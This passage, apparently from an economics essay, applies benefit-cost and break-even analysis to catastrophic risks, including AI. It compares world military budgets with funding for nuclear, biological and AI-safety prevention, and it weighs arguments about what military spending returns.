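| 1 in 100,000 | $100 | $100 |
| 0.1% | $10,000 | $8,500 |
| 1% | $100,000 | $36,000 |
| 10% | $1 million | $53,000 |
| Certain death | $10 million | $55,700 |

Simple multiplication works in the first row but fails badly further down. Martin and Pindyck put the value of a statistical life at 3 to 10 times what a person consumes in a lifetime, so nobody could pay it in full. Borrowing, or spreading the payments over a lifetime, would raise the limit on what a person can pay but not remove it.

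Weitzman gives a more extreme example. If avoiding the end of civilisation is worth 1,000 years of consumption per person, and the probability of that end is 0.5%, multiplying the two gives five years of consumption, but the formula gives 83% of one year's. If avoiding it is worth 100 years of consumption, the formula gives 33%, so raising the value of life tenfold raises the payment only two and a half times.

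The $7,500 trillion at stake in the agency illustration is about 64 times the world's annual output. The world could never pay that much, so the figure is safe to use only for small changes in risk. The agency's benefit of $750 billion comes to about $89 per person, well within the range where multiplying the amount at stake by the change in risk works. Shulman and Thornley's cautious case comes to about $3,900 per American before discounting, which is close to the limit of that range if people paid it in one year but not if they spread it over ten. Jones avoided the problem by modelling one person who divides a fixed income between consumption and safety.

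Pay for dangerous jobs also can't settle how much preventing extinction is worth, because workers who take those jobs expect their family, savings and neighbours to outlast an accident, and none of these would outlast an extinction. That difference could make the right figure much higher than the summed value of individual lives, but the small amount Americans have spent on asteroid defence suggests a much lower one.

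### Very small chances of very large gains

Counting future generations creates a different problem. Millett and Snyder-Beattie allowed for 10 million billion future years of life. At $100,000 each, these are worth a billion trillion dollars (10²¹). At that value, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a thousand trillion is worth $1 million. Anyone seeking $1 million can claim that their project does this, and nobody can disprove it. Nor can anyone rule out that the project also raises the risk by the same amount, which would make its expected benefit zero.

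One response is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, as Posner partly did by reducing the value of life for dangers less likely than one in a million. Weitzman objects that such cut-offs are arbitrary, since they turn a small and imprecise probability into exactly zero. An official could also split one serious danger into many causes, each below the threshold, and ignore them all. Capping the stakes, as in the asteroid example, works better. So does moving a speculative estimate towards the typical return for its kind, because an estimate based on a claim that no evidence could contradict then moves almost all the way to that return.

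The objection is much weaker against estimates that count only people alive today. The illustrative agency covers its cost if it lowers the chance of disaster by 1 in 150,000. Workers and car buyers face risks of about that size, and economists estimate the value of life from their choices. It remains doubtful whether an agency could lower the risk by that much.

### Precaution instead of arithmetic

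Some lawyers think governments should act on a serious threat before its probability is known. This idea, the precautionary principle, emerged in environmental law in the 1980s and later spread to treaties on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that it is now a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it already obliges states to regulate AI.

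Several courts have moved toward requiring precaution. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that states must take precautions wherever there are "plausible indications of potential risks". The European Court of Human Rights relied on the precautionary principle in 2009 when it found that Romania had failed to assess an industrial hazard properly. But a World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of law, and some scholars confine it to the environment. The paper accepts that the exact obligation is unclear. Even a firm duty to act wouldn't settle whether a government should spend $5 billion or $500 billion.

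The best practical argument for precaution is that an irreversible loss leaves no chance to learn from it. During the 1991 climate negotiations, the ambassador of Vanuatu, a small island state, said of conclusive evidence, "The proof, we fear, will kill us." Weitzman described the dismal theorem as a generalised precautionary principle, but warned that taking it too literally could freeze all progress. Remedies also carry a risk of extreme harm. Weitzman's examples are nuclear power and deliberate interference with the climate. For AI, one could add the patients who die while cures are delayed.

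John McGinnis objects that regulation would give up concrete benefits to avert a speculative danger. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds a harm that GDP doesn't measure. It argues that the larger danger is hasty responses to technology, which may sacrifice the durability of law and its equal application to everyone. The Cato Institute's *Why AI Overregulation Could Kill World's Next Tech Revolution* reports forecasts that AI will raise American GDP by 1% to 2% over a decade, or by as much as 15%.

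Arithmetic can partly test whether McGinnis is right about the costs. Suppose regulation forfeits a tenth of AI's contribution to growth, and that contribution builds up steadily over ten years. The United States would lose about $150 billion over the decade if AI would otherwise add 1% to GDP, and about $2.3 trillion if it would add 15%. A disaster that kills five-ninths of Americans, valued at $7 million each, would cost about $1,280 trillion. Regulation would therefore repay its cost if it lowered the risk of such a disaster over the decade by 0.012 percentage points in the first case and 0.18 points in the second. Someone who thinks the whole risk is 0.01% should agree with McGinnis in both cases. Someone who thinks it is 5% needs regulation to remove less than a twenty-fifth of it. Calling AI's benefits concrete doesn't settle the question, particularly as a 15% gain is also a forecast.

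Livermore thinks the problem is less benefit-cost analysis itself than where governments apply it, and that many available measures against catastrophic risks would pass a benefit-cost test under current methods. He proposes a Catastrophic Risk Review, led by the White House office that reviews regulations, to look for worthwhile measures that no agency has proposed. As a precedent, the office sent agencies "prompt letters" under George W. Bush, urging them to take actions whose benefits exceeded their costs.

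### Judging without a single ratio

An analyst who distrusts one of the inputs can use break-even analysis to find the value that input would need for the benefits to equal the cost. Dividing a measure's cost by the loss it guards against gives the smallest cut in probability that would justify it. OMB's Circular A-4 calls this threshold analysis and recommends it for benefits that agencies can't measure. The method works for any spending meant to prevent a disaster, including a defence budget.

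| Value of a life | Cut needed if the agency costs only its $50 billion budget | Cut needed if its rules also lower world output by 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 205 |
| $1.5 million | 1 in 150,000 | 1 in 6,150 |
| $7 million | 1 in 700,000 | 1 in 28,700 |

The illustration assumed a cut in risk of 1 in 10,000. If the agency's only cost is its budget, that cut is enough to break even in the last two rows of the table. If its rules also slow growth, the cut is enough only in the last row. The reader then has to judge only whether the agency can achieve the cut, which is still a guess for a new kind of institution. Break-even figures also can't rank two projects without an estimate of what each would achieve.

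Another method is to choose an acceptable level of risk and look for the cheapest way to reach it. This fits the Rio Declaration's call for "cost-effective measures" and avoids putting an explicit price on billions of lives, though the choice of target still implies one. Suppose three measures would each lower the chance of a disaster by 0.02 percentage points, at $5 billion, $20 billion and $100 billion. To cut the risk by 0.04 points, a government buys the first two for $25 billion. To cut it by 0.06 points, it must buy the third as well. If the disaster would kill 5 billion people, the third measure avoids a million expected deaths at $100,000 each, so buying it implies that a life is worth at least that much. For AI, nobody could measure whether the government had reached its target.

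A third approach is to vary the doubtful assumptions and see whether the decision changes. Nordhaus suggests a test based on building codes. Planners first consider only earthquakes expected once in a hundred years and decide how far from a fault people may build. They then repeat the exercise for the thousand-year earthquake, the ten-thousand-year earthquake and so on. If the safe distance levels off, rare events matter but the method works. If it keeps growing, as it would under the dismal theorem, there is no best policy.

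The simulated agency passes this test. The table shows the mean recalculated with the benefits in the most favourable rounds of the simulation set to zero.

| Share of rounds ignored | Mean ratio | Mean ratio if world output also falls by 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 26 | 1.1 |
| Top 1% | 68 | 2.8 |
| Top 0.1% | 92 | 3.8 |
| Top 0.01% | 102 | 4.2 |
| None | 106 | 4.4 |

Both columns converge. But if the agency's rules slow growth, nearly all of its net gain comes from the best tenth of the rounds, and a government that doubts those rounds are realistic has little reason to build the agency.

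Varying the assumptions can also show which choice remains worthwhile under all of them. *Averting Catastrophes* finds the best combination of its seven projects at many levels of risk aversion and impatience. That combination varies widely and includes all seven only when both are low, but it includes preventing a mega-virus at every level considered.

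## How much goes to armed forces, and how much to preventing catastrophes?

The illustrative AI agency would cost $5 billion a year, which the world's armed forces spend every 15 hours. The table compares recent military spending with budgets for preventing nuclear, biological and AI catastrophes.

| Budget | Period | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| World military expenditure | 2025 | $2,887 billion (2.5% of world output) | Pay, pensions, operations, equipment, research and military aid |
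| US military expenditure | 2025 | $954 billion (3.1% of GDP) | The same items |
| US Defense Department, approved | Fiscal 2026 | $1,010 billion | The department alone |
| US Defense Department, requested | Fiscal 2027 | $1,450 billion | Includes $350 billion that needs a separate law |
| Military research in that request | Fiscal 2027 | $344 billion | Research, development, testing and evaluation |
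| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | 2026 | €442 million | Regular budget, including €171 million for nuclear verification |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Yearly | $2.1 million | Meetings and a small support unit |
| Pandemic Fund | February 2026 | $500 million | One round of grants, not a yearly budget |
| US AI Safety Institute | 2024 | $10 million | One government institute |
| AI safety research worldwide | 2023 | $100 million to $200 million | Rough estimate of funding from all sources |

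### What counts as military spending

The figures for 2025 come from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026). They include all government spending on current armed forces, and count military aid as spending by the donor. They exclude veterans' benefits, civil defence and the destruction of old weapons. Weapons are usually a minority of the total, so SIPRI's *Global military spending rise continues as European and Asian expenditures surge* (2026) discourages the term "arms spending".

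Parts of the world total for military spending are uncertain. SIPRI has to estimate China's spending ($336 billion) and Russia's ($190 billion), and about 79% of Russia's national defence budget is now classified. Iran pays for some of its missiles and drones with oil revenue that never appears in its official budget. The total also leaves out several countries, including North Korea, Venezuela and the United Arab Emirates. These gaps matter when comparing Russia with Germany, but much less when comparing military spending with prevention budgets that are thousands of times smaller.

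American military spending fell by 7.5% in 2025, mainly because Congress approved no new military aid for Ukraine. But the White House (2026) has asked for $1.5 trillion for defence in fiscal 2027, which runs from October 2026 to September 2027, an increase of 42%. The Congressional Research Service puts the Defense Department's part of the request at $1.45 trillion.

Congress seems likely to approve a total nearer $1.1 trillion than $1.5 trillion. The $350 billion depends on a separate budget bill that appears to have hit a dead end, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*. The two chambers had not agreed on totals either, and a government shutdown was possible on 11 December. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $1,073 billion, excluding military construction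 and nuclear weapons programmes, which other bills cover.

Money that Congress approves can also take years to spend. Congress allocated $127 billion to the Defense Department for Ukraine between 2022 and 2025, and the department had paid out $65.1 billion of it by the end of 2025. A country's budget for next year therefore measures something different from its spending last year.

What counts as military spending is changing too. NATO members agreed in 2025 to spend 5% of GDP by 2035, including up to 1.5% of GDP on "defence- and security-related" items such as protecting infrastructure and preparing civilians for emergencies. For the United States, 1.5% of GDP is about $460 billion a year. Some pandemic preparation might qualify, so a government could raise its "defence" spending and its catastrophe prevention with the same money. It could also relabel roads and bridges, and SIPRI mentions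 a reported Italian attempt to count a bridge to Sicily. SIPRI's *Military expenditure* notes that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has called for rebalancing military spending to support development.

### What the prevention budgets cover

The IAEA, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, lists total resources of €759 million for 2026 in *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025), but €187.6 million of that is for activities that nobody has funded yet. Its regular budget is €442.1 million, the same as in 2025, although the agency now inspects a record amount of nuclear material. After inflation, the freeze is a cut of 3.8% a year. The G-77 (2026), a group of developing countries, pointed out to the agency's board that the draft budget for 2027 continues the freeze.

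The agency has less cash than its frozen budget suggests. In June 2026, more than half of its member states had not paid their contributions for the year, and it could cover its operations only until mid-August, according to the European Union's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026).

The Biological Weapons Convention has 187 member states and a budget of just over $2.1 million a year, according to *Biological Weapons Convention* (2022), an introduction to the treaty. That is 73 cents for every $1 million the world spends on armed forces. But the convention has no inspectors, so it has little to spend money on until its members agree to allow inspections.

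CBW Events' *End of the first week* (2024) reports on negotiations in Geneva over the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States proposed an organisation that would visit high-security laboratories and military biodefence sites. It would cost about half as much as the body that polices chemical weapons, which the US delegation put at €82 million a year. That is about €41 million, roughly twenty times the convention's present budget. Any NATO member could afford this, but disagreement about inspections keeps the budget down. Another delegation wanted the visits to be voluntary, and the United States said they would not be.

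The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, helps poorer countries detect and contain outbreaks. Its headline total of $11.5 billion consists of $1.4 billion in grants from the fund, $4.0 billion from the countries that receive them, and $6.1 billion from international partners (Pandemic Fund, 2026). Some of the partners' money might have gone to the same countries without the fund. Countries asked for more than six times what the fund had to give. In February it announced third-round awards of $499.6 million to 20 projects (Pandemic Fund, 2026).

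*The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, Lee's 2025 open letter, cites a 2024 budget of $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute and a 2023 estimate of $100 million to $200 million for AI safety research worldwide. The AI industry has grown enormously since then, and safety funding has probably grown with it. The worldwide estimate also depends on what counts as safety research, which is hard to separate from ordinary AI development, an objection Lashkari raised to Jones's model.

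The table makes the gap between military and prevention budgets look wider than it is because it compares military spending with the budgets of international secretariats. National governments pay for most of the work these secretariats coordinate, through health ministries, laboratories and nuclear regulators. Some military spending also directly affects the risk of catastrophe. In 2025 the United States allocated $9.9 billion to its new nuclear-armed submarines, about twenty times the IAEA's regular budget. Supporters expect the submarines to deter a nuclear war, while critics fear that such programmes make one more likely.

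Even the largest proposals for preventing catastrophes would cost much less than military budgets. Shulman and Thornley's package would cost $40 billion a year, about 4% of American military expenditure in 2025. Jones's proposed 1% of GDP would be about a third of that expenditure.

### The argument from 8,000 to 1

Lee's letter compares roughly $800 billion of American military spending with $0.1 billion for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. Lee writes that anyone who spends 8,000 times less on alignment than on the military must believe that the risk from AI is 8,000 times smaller.

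Lee assumes that the military danger to a powerful country is no worse than an 8% chance by 2100 of a catastrophe that kills one person in ten. An AI risk 8,000 times smaller would be a 0.001% chance. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate for an AI catastrophe on that scale was 2.1% among superforecasters and 12% among AI experts.

A politician who sees a 0.05% chance that further study would reveal a risk above 2% must already put the risk at 0.001% or more, because 0.05% × 2% = 0.001%. So a politician who puts the risk at only 0.001% must be at least 99.95% sure that the forecasters won't convince them it is above 2%.

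Lee's ratio of 8,000 compares one country's military budget with the whole world's alignment funding. Global military spending is between 14,000 and 29,000 times global alignment funding. The Pentagon's request for research alone, which the Congressional Research Service puts at $343.7 billion, is about 1,700 to 3,400 times global alignment funding. All of these ratios use old figures for AI. If alignment funding has grown tenfold since 2023, Lee's ratio falls to 800.

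The 8% is an unsourced assumption, but its exact value hardly matters, because even if a military catastrophe by 2100 were certain, an AI risk 8,000 times smaller would be 0.0125%, far below the forecasters' medians.

### What the spending rule implies

The argument depends much more on a footnote, in which Lee assumes that extra money is about as good at reducing AI risk as it is at reducing military risk. Jones's spending rule, which balances lost consumption against lower risk, shows what follows without that assumption:

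s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v.

Here s is the budget's share of income, η the elasticity, δ the remaining risk and v the value of a life. When s is small, s / (1 − s) is almost equal to s. Even the American military's 3.1% of GDP becomes only 3.2%. If both dangers threaten the same people, v is the same for both and cancels when one budget is divided by the other:

military budget ÷ alignment budget = (η × δ for the military) ÷ (η × δ for AI).

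Two equal risks can therefore justify unequal budgets. If a 1% increase in spending removes a hundred times as much of one risk as of the other, the best budget for the first is a hundred times larger. The risk in the formula is the risk that remains after current spending, so a danger can look small because a large budget is already reducing it. In that case, cutting the budget would be a mistake.

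Given Lee's 8% for the military, a ratio of 8,000 is right only if a 1% increase in military spending reduces the risk it addresses by a percentage many times larger than a 1% increase in alignment spending does. The last column of the table shows how many times larger that percentage must be.

| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | Who gives it | Multiple needed to justify 8,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
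| 0.001% | Lee's implied belief | 1 |
| 2.1% | Median superforecaster | 2,100 |
| 5% | Median member of the public | 5,000 |
| 12% | Median AI expert | 12,000 |

A multiple of 5,000 sounds absurd, but equal effectiveness is also a strange assumption. One per cent of the military budget is $8 billion, and one per cent of the alignment budget is $1 million. Lee's footnote therefore implies that $1 million of alignment research reduces AI risk by the same fraction as $8 billion of military spending reduces the military risk.

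If the military budget is about right, its last dollar yields roughly a dollar of benefit. On Lee's assumption and a 5% AI risk, the next dollar of alignment spending would yield $8,000 × 5/8, or $5,000. Smallpox eradication returned $159 per dollar by Fenner's figures, so an estimate that an untested programme would do thirty times better deserves a large discount.

Lee's conclusion holds even if military spending reduces risk much more effectively than alignment spending. Lee imagines that 10% more spending cuts the military risk by 10% but cuts AI risk by only 0.1%, a 100-fold difference. The next dollar spent on alignment would still return $50. The best alignment budget would be 1/160 of the military's, or $5 billion a year, which is fifty times the figure in the letter. A politician defending the present budgets would have to put AI risk at 0.1% or less. The required certainty falls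 from 99.95% to 95%, which is still more than most people can claim on a question that divides experts.

The $5 billion figure depends on two weak assumptions. The first is that η stays the same as the budget grows, whereas on Jones's curve a 1% increase removes very little risk when the budget is tiny and more as it expands. The second is that the military budget is correct. If that budget is twice as large as it should be, the matching alignment budget falls by half. A government could meet Lee's demand for consistency by cutting its armed forces, without spending more on AI.

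### Replies to the letter

Lee's readers focused on the footnote. One pointed out that governments know how to turn money into military strength but not into AI safety, and asked what Lee would buy. Lee answered with an imaginary country whose enemies have built drone swarms that no known defence can stop. Lee argued that this country would pay its experts to try many ideas rather than cut its military budget because they had no solution yet. The reader replied that only "concrete plans translate into a budget".

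The reader's objection is strong against giving alignment researchers anything like $800 billion, but much weaker against spending a few billion, because that money has identifiable uses. Lee suggests better protection of AI companies against hackers, safety methods that look promising but cost too much for companies to adopt, and a reserve to compensate workers and businesses if governments ever have to shut AI systems down. The monitoring hardware in Plan A would cost single-digit billions of dollars by itself.

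Lee also argues that uncertainty can't justify a tiny budget, because even a 50% chance that 10% more spending cuts AI risk by 10% gives an expected cut of 5%. The averaging is correct, and if AI risk is 5%, the chance would have to be below 1 in 5,000 to justify the present ratio. But this is the chance that $1 million can do proportionally as much as $8 billion, and a sceptic could reasonably think it very small.

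Another reader objected that nobody in a democracy has to believe in a ratio of 8,000, and that military spending is easier to agree on because it keeps voters employed and follows last year's budget. Lee accepted that politicians with such motives would probably ignore the letter. These motives explain how the budgets became so unequal, but they are no reason to think the budgets are right.

The same reader suspected that more spending on AI safety would mostly speed AI up. Lee replies that, because safety research starts from such a small base, an extra billion dollars each for safety and capabilities would multiply safety funding by at least five but add at most 0.5% to the $200 billion or more that companies spend on making AI more capable. That assumes both would rise by the same amount. If alarmed governments put $100 billion into winning the race for every $1 billion they gave to safety,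 capabilities spending would rise by 17% to 50%, and the extra safety research would have to deal with a faster-moving technology.

### Leaving the military out

A larger alignment budget can be justified without comparing it with military spending. Growiec and Prettner call present investment in AI safety alarmingly low because of what people would pay to avoid extinction, and don't mention parity with military budgets. A break-even calculation can start from a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2100, or about 0.067% a year. If the catastrophe would kill a tenth of Americans, that is 22,000 expected deaths a year, worth $154 billion at $7 million each. Doubling an alignment budget of $100 million would break even, before discounting, if it removed one part in 1,500 of the risk.

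As before, whether it would do so is unknown. On Jones's curve, the extra money falls short by a factor of about 55. Gan's estimates of what safety research achieves are at least several hundred times higher, and on those the money easily meets the threshold.

The same test can be applied to the American military budget using Lee's numbers. An 8% chance by 2100 is about 0.11% a year, and if one person in ten dies, the average American's annual risk of death is 0.011%. If a life is worth 180 years of consumption, the expected loss is about 2% of a year's consumption. For 3.1% of GDP to be the right budget, 1% more military spending would have to cut the risk by about 1.6%, which seems a large effect when the budget is already the world's largest. So the danger may be greater than Lee assumes, or the budget may be too big. Most of the budget's defenders would say that armed forces also protect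 territory, allies and trade, so counting only deaths in a catastrophe leaves out most of the benefits.

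## What does military spending return?

Armed forces may well protect territory, allies and trade, but there is no agreed way to value that protection in money. Unlike a vaccine or a flood wall, an army has no standard benefit-cost ratio.

### Why no standard ratio exists

The return on military spending is hard to measure partly because of how statisticians value output. National accounts record a loaf of bread at the price customers paid. Defence isn't sold to customers, so statisticians value it at what it costs to provide, mainly pay, supplies and wear on equipment. If a government raises every soldier's pay by a tenth, the army's recorded output rises even though the army can do no more than before. Measured this way, a dollar spent on defence always yields a dollar of output, so the benefit-cost ratio would be 1 for any army, however effective.

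People sometimes quote the fiscal multiplier, the amount by which GDP rises when a government spends one more dollar, as the return on military spending. *Wars Impose Lasting Economic Costs, While More Defense Spending Means Hard Choices* (Balima, Lagerborg and Weaver, 2026) reports on International Monetary Fund (IMF) research into large military build-ups in 164 countries since the Second World War. It finds that GDP typically rises by almost one dollar for each extra dollar of military spending, so the country gains soldiers and equipment while its civilian output stays about the same. The multiplier does not measure whether those soldiers and equipment are worth having. Governments mostly borrow to pay for build-ups, so the cost comes later than the growth. A typical build-up adds 2.7 percentage points of GDP to military spending, and within three years public debt is about 7 points of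 GDP higher.

The main benefit of an army is the wars it prevents, which nobody can observe. After thirty years of peace, a country can't tell from the peace alone whether its army deterred an attack or nobody ever planned one. Comparing countries doesn't solve the problem, because governments arm when they feel threatened. About half of the large build-ups since 1946 came shortly before or after the start of a war at home. That pattern alone doesn't show whether build-ups lead to war or governments arm because they expect one.

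### How much safety must the money buy?

The break-even analysis used for the AI agency also works for an army. If a war would cost a country a full year's output, spending an extra 1% of output on its forces every year must lower the yearly chance of war by at least one percentage point to pay for itself. If the war would cost only 20% of a year's output, the spending must lower that chance by at least five points (1% ÷ 0.2).

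Most countries' annual risk of a major war is too low to fall by five percentage points. Using data that start in 1870, Schularick (2024) estimates that the chance of a major war within a country's borders, defined as one with more than 10,000 casualties, is 1.3% a year. For the average country, even a one-point cut would remove more than three-quarters of that risk. A country with a hostile neighbour may face a risk of 10% a year, so a five-point cut there is at least possible.

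The return on military spending depends heavily on what a war costs. *The Price of War* (Federle, Meier and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest study of this cost, covering 60 economies over 150 years. In a war of average intensity, output in the country where it is fought falls by almost 10% relative to its earlier trend, and consumer prices rise by about 20%. If output stayed 10% lower for ten years, the total loss would equal one year's output.

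The IMF's estimate is lower, partly because its data include many smaller conflicts. Balima, Ladreit and colleagues (2026) find that output falls by about 3% when fighting starts and is about 7% lower within five years. The losses over those five years add up to roughly 30% of one year's output, though output stays lower for at least a decade.

Neither figure includes the value of the lives lost. Federle and colleagues find that casualties in wars between states, counting dead, wounded, missing and captured, average 3.5% of the population of the country where the fighting happens. The political scientists Coe and Dalton, in *Arming Costs Humanity More Than War*, value a life at about 150 times output per head, close to the value implied by what people and governments in rich and poor countries pay for safety. If a quarter of these casualties die, the deaths add a loss worth 1.3 years of output,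 more than the lost production. Some of the dead will be foreign soldiers, whose deaths are a loss to their own countries.

A large modern war can also destroy much more than a year's output. The Kiel Institute (2024), a German economic research centre, estimated that the Russian invasion would cost Ukraine about $120 billion of output by 2026 and more than $950 billion of buildings, machines and infrastructure. Ukraine produced about $200 billion a year before the invasion, so the destroyed capital alone is worth almost five years' output. Adding the two losses would count some of the damage twice, because a factory's value reflects what it would have produced. The institute based its estimates on an early draft of *The Price of War*, in which neighbouring countries typically lost more than 10% of output. The published version puts a close trading partner's loss at 2%, so the figure for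 Ukraine may be too high as well.

| Loss from one war | Years of output | Cut in the yearly chance that repays 1% of output a year | As a share of a 1.3% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 20% lower for one year | 0.2 | 5 points | More than all of it |
| Output 3% lower at first, 7% lower after five years | 0.3 | 3.3 points | More than all of it |
| Output 10% lower for ten years | 1 | 1 point | 77% |
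| The same, and 0.9% of the population killed | 2.3 | 0.43 points | 33% |
| Capital destroyed on the scale estimated for Ukraine | 4.8 | 0.21 points | 16% |

These rows leave out what a defeated country can lose besides people and property, such as its independence. For a government that fears conquest, this may be the largest loss, in which case the table overstates the cut it needs.

### Arming compared with fighting

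Coe and Dalton asked whether the world loses more by preparing for war or by waging it. They measured the cost of preparing by military spending. For war, they had good data only on battle deaths, so they estimated war's other losses from those.

One way to estimate a war's cost is to value each battle death at 150 times output per head in the soldier's country, then multiply by a factor that covers the other losses, including wounded people, wrecked property and disrupted trade. If a war kills 10,000 soldiers from a country that produces $2,000 a head, each death counts as $300,000 and the deaths total $3 billion. With a multiplier of 10, the war cost that country $30 billion.

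The multipliers come from detailed studies of a few wars. Excluding military spending, the multiplier was 9.8 for Iraq in its war with Iran in the 1980s and 34.3 for the United States in its war in Iraq. Coe and Dalton argue that the multiplier rises with income because richer countries' armies risk more equipment and fewer people. Their most cautious method assigns the Iraqi multiplier to every country poorer than Iraq and the American one to every richer country. They chose each step to raise the estimated cost of war relative to the cost of arming.

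Even so, from 1960 to 2008 arming cost between 1.09 and 3.49 times as much as war, depending on the method and on how much wartime spending is attributed to the war itself. The paper's introduction gives the ratio as "at least three times", but only the most favourable of its eight combinations supports this.

The paper is a draft, and its robustness test contains an error. It reports that, under the cautious method, war would cost more than arming only if both reference multipliers were four times too low. But under that method the cost of every war is proportional to one of the two multipliers, so doubling both doubles the cost of all wars. Arming initially costs only 1.94 to 2.24 times as much as war, so multipliers a little over twice as high would be enough to make war cost more.

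The assumption about poor countries is also doubtful. Hunger and disease can kill many more people than battle does, and if they kill 20 people for every soldier killed in battle, the deaths alone give a multiplier of 21, twice the supposed ceiling. Correcting this would change the total less than one might expect, because the method values a death at $150,000 in a country that produces $1,000 per person, and an American death at about 85 times as much. Most recent wars have been in poor countries, so using a single worldwide value of life could greatly raise the estimated cost of war without changing the cost of arming.

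Even if the ratios are right, they don't show that the money was wasted, because they count only the cost of the wars that happened, and arming may have prevented others. Arming that cost 1.09 times as much as war repaid itself if war without it would have cost at least 2.09 times as much as it did. At the top of the range, war would have had to cost at least 4.49 times as much. Those are large effects, but the period contains no war between great powers, and preventing one would have been enough. The Second World War killed about 70 million people. At the $1.5 million a life used for the illustrative AI agency, those deaths cost $105 trillion, or 36 years of military spending at the 2025 level.

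### The case that defence pays

Deterrence assumes that a potential attacker weighs what it would gain against what it would lose. Military forces can deter an attack by making it likely to fail or by threatening losses greater than the gains. *Preparing for the wrong war?* (de Coning and Sandvik, 2025) explains that NATO's spending target of 5% of GDP rests on this logic.

Europe's extra military spending could plausibly break even. A country that moves from 2% of GDP to 3.5% spends another 1.5% of its output every year, leaving out the further 1.5% that NATO members may spend on related items. A war on its own soil with damage on the scale of Ukraine's, plus the deaths in the table, would cost it about six years' output. The extra spending breaks even if it cuts the chance of such a war by 0.25 percentage points a year, or about 2.5 points over a decade. Someone in Estonia could easily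 believe that rearmament lowers the ten-year risk from 5% to 2.5%. In Portugal the direct danger is smaller, and the case depends more on what Portuguese forces do for the alliance.

Protecting trade does not by itself justify the extra military spending. The war in Ukraine would cost countries outside it about $250 billion of output, including $70 billion for the European Union, according to a summary of the Kiel estimates by the German science news service idw. The EU's loss is about 0.4% of one year's output, less than the extra spending would cost in four months.

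Armed forces can also work as insurance by limiting the damage if deterrence fails. Studies of war costs offer some evidence for this. Federle and colleagues find that countries fighting on someone else's territory suffer no fall in output, and the IMF finds no statistically significant fall. A country that keeps the fighting away from home avoids most of the measured economic loss. But the fighting then happens in another country, so a high return for one government may be no return for the world.

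People who worry about military weakness can cite Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait, a rich country with a small army. Kuwait could hardly have matched Iraq alone, and a coalition led by the United States drove the Iraqis out. Much of the benefit of military spending reaches allies who didn't pay for it. Cases like Kuwait's are also a biased sample, because people forget the weak countries that nobody attacked.

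The theory that Coe and Dalton rely on supports a narrower argument. More arms embolden a country as much as they deter its opponents, so a build-up does not automatically change the chance of war. The effect depends on whether the build-up opens or closes a gap in strength. If a rival is visibly growing stronger, matching it removes the moment when an attack would be tempting. If a country arms first, its rival may attack before the new weapons arrive.

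### The case that it often does not

The fullest official argument against rising military budgets is the United Nations' *The Security We Need*, which Secretary-General António Guterres published in September 2025 at the request of member states. It treats military spending as only one of many things that security depends on. Training, planning and corruption affect what the money achieves, and a major weapon can take more than ten years to arrive. Somalia's government halved the cost of its soldiers' rations by buying them centrally through competitive contracts. That saving could reduce its military spending without weakening its army, so a budget is a poor measure of what an army can do.

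The report also argues that military build-ups provoke each other. In East and South-East Asia, when one country spends more, its neighbours tend to follow. In 2024, more than 100 of the 149 countries with data increased their military spending. If a rival matches every rise, both countries pay more without becoming safer, and they may become less safe because each sees the other's new weapons as evidence of bad intentions.

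De Coning and Sandvik cite research finding that sustained military build-ups are associated with a higher probability of war. They stress that the risk depends on other conditions, and they don't oppose European rearmament but recommend keeping up diplomacy, trade and scientific links while countries arm. They also mention the theory that leaders in economic trouble start wars to rally support at home. If that theory is right, an expensive arms race could make an adversary more dangerous. The statistical link doesn't show that build-ups cause war, since countries arm because they expect to fight, as described above. The same objection applies to the United Nations report's observation that security has worsened while budgets have grown, because the report lists the war in Ukraine as a cause of the growth.

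The United Nations press release *Record military spending threatens global peace and development, new UN report warns* (2025) says that world military spending will reach $6.6 trillion by 2035 "if current trends persist". But the report it accompanies projects $4.4 trillion if the trend of the past five years continues, and $6.6 trillion only if every NATO member spends 5% of GDP on its forces. Up to 1.5 points of NATO's 5% target can go on other things, and if members spent 3.5% on their forces, the total would be about $5.2 trillion.

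The strongest evidence on lost development concerns poorer countries. The press release links a 1% rise in military spending in low- and middle-income countries to an almost equal fall in public health services. Governments there have less room to borrow, and Balima and colleagues note that when governments pay for military build-ups by shifting money from other priorities, spending on social protection, health and education falls.

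If the money would otherwise have gone to something that returns 4 for every 1 spent, like the median measure against natural disasters, an extra 1% of output spent on the military must produce benefits worth 4% of output to break even. If a war would cost one year's output, the extra spending must cut the yearly chance of war by four percentage points instead of one.

The United Nations also compares how many jobs $1 billion of spending creates, which is about 11,200 in the military, 17,200 in health care and 26,700 in education. This is a weak argument against defence spending, because workers are a cost in a benefit-cost analysis. The benefit is what the soldiers and teachers achieve, so a programme that needs more workers for the same result is worse.

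### Cutting together and cutting alone

Suppose two rival countries dispute territory and influence worth 400 in total, and each gets a share equal to its share of their combined military spending. If each spends 100, each gets 200, a net gain of 100. Spending one more unit would then win a country almost exactly one more unit of the prize, so neither has a reason to spend more or less.

| A spends | B spends | A's gain after costs | B's gain after costs |
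|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 50 | 100 | 83 | 167 |
| 50 | 50 | 150 | 150 |

If A halves its forces alone, it loses and B gains. If both halve them, the balance stays the same and each keeps the 50 it saved. But if A keeps the bargain and B doesn't, B gets 167 instead of 150.

The example also shows why two competent analysts can give opposite answers about the return on defence. The last unit each country spends has a marginal ratio of 1 for that country but zero for the two together, because the disputed prize is worth 400 however they divide it. Each country overvalues its arms because part of the benefit is a loss to somebody else, whereas it undervalues its spending on a global public good such as asteroid defence because others share the benefit.

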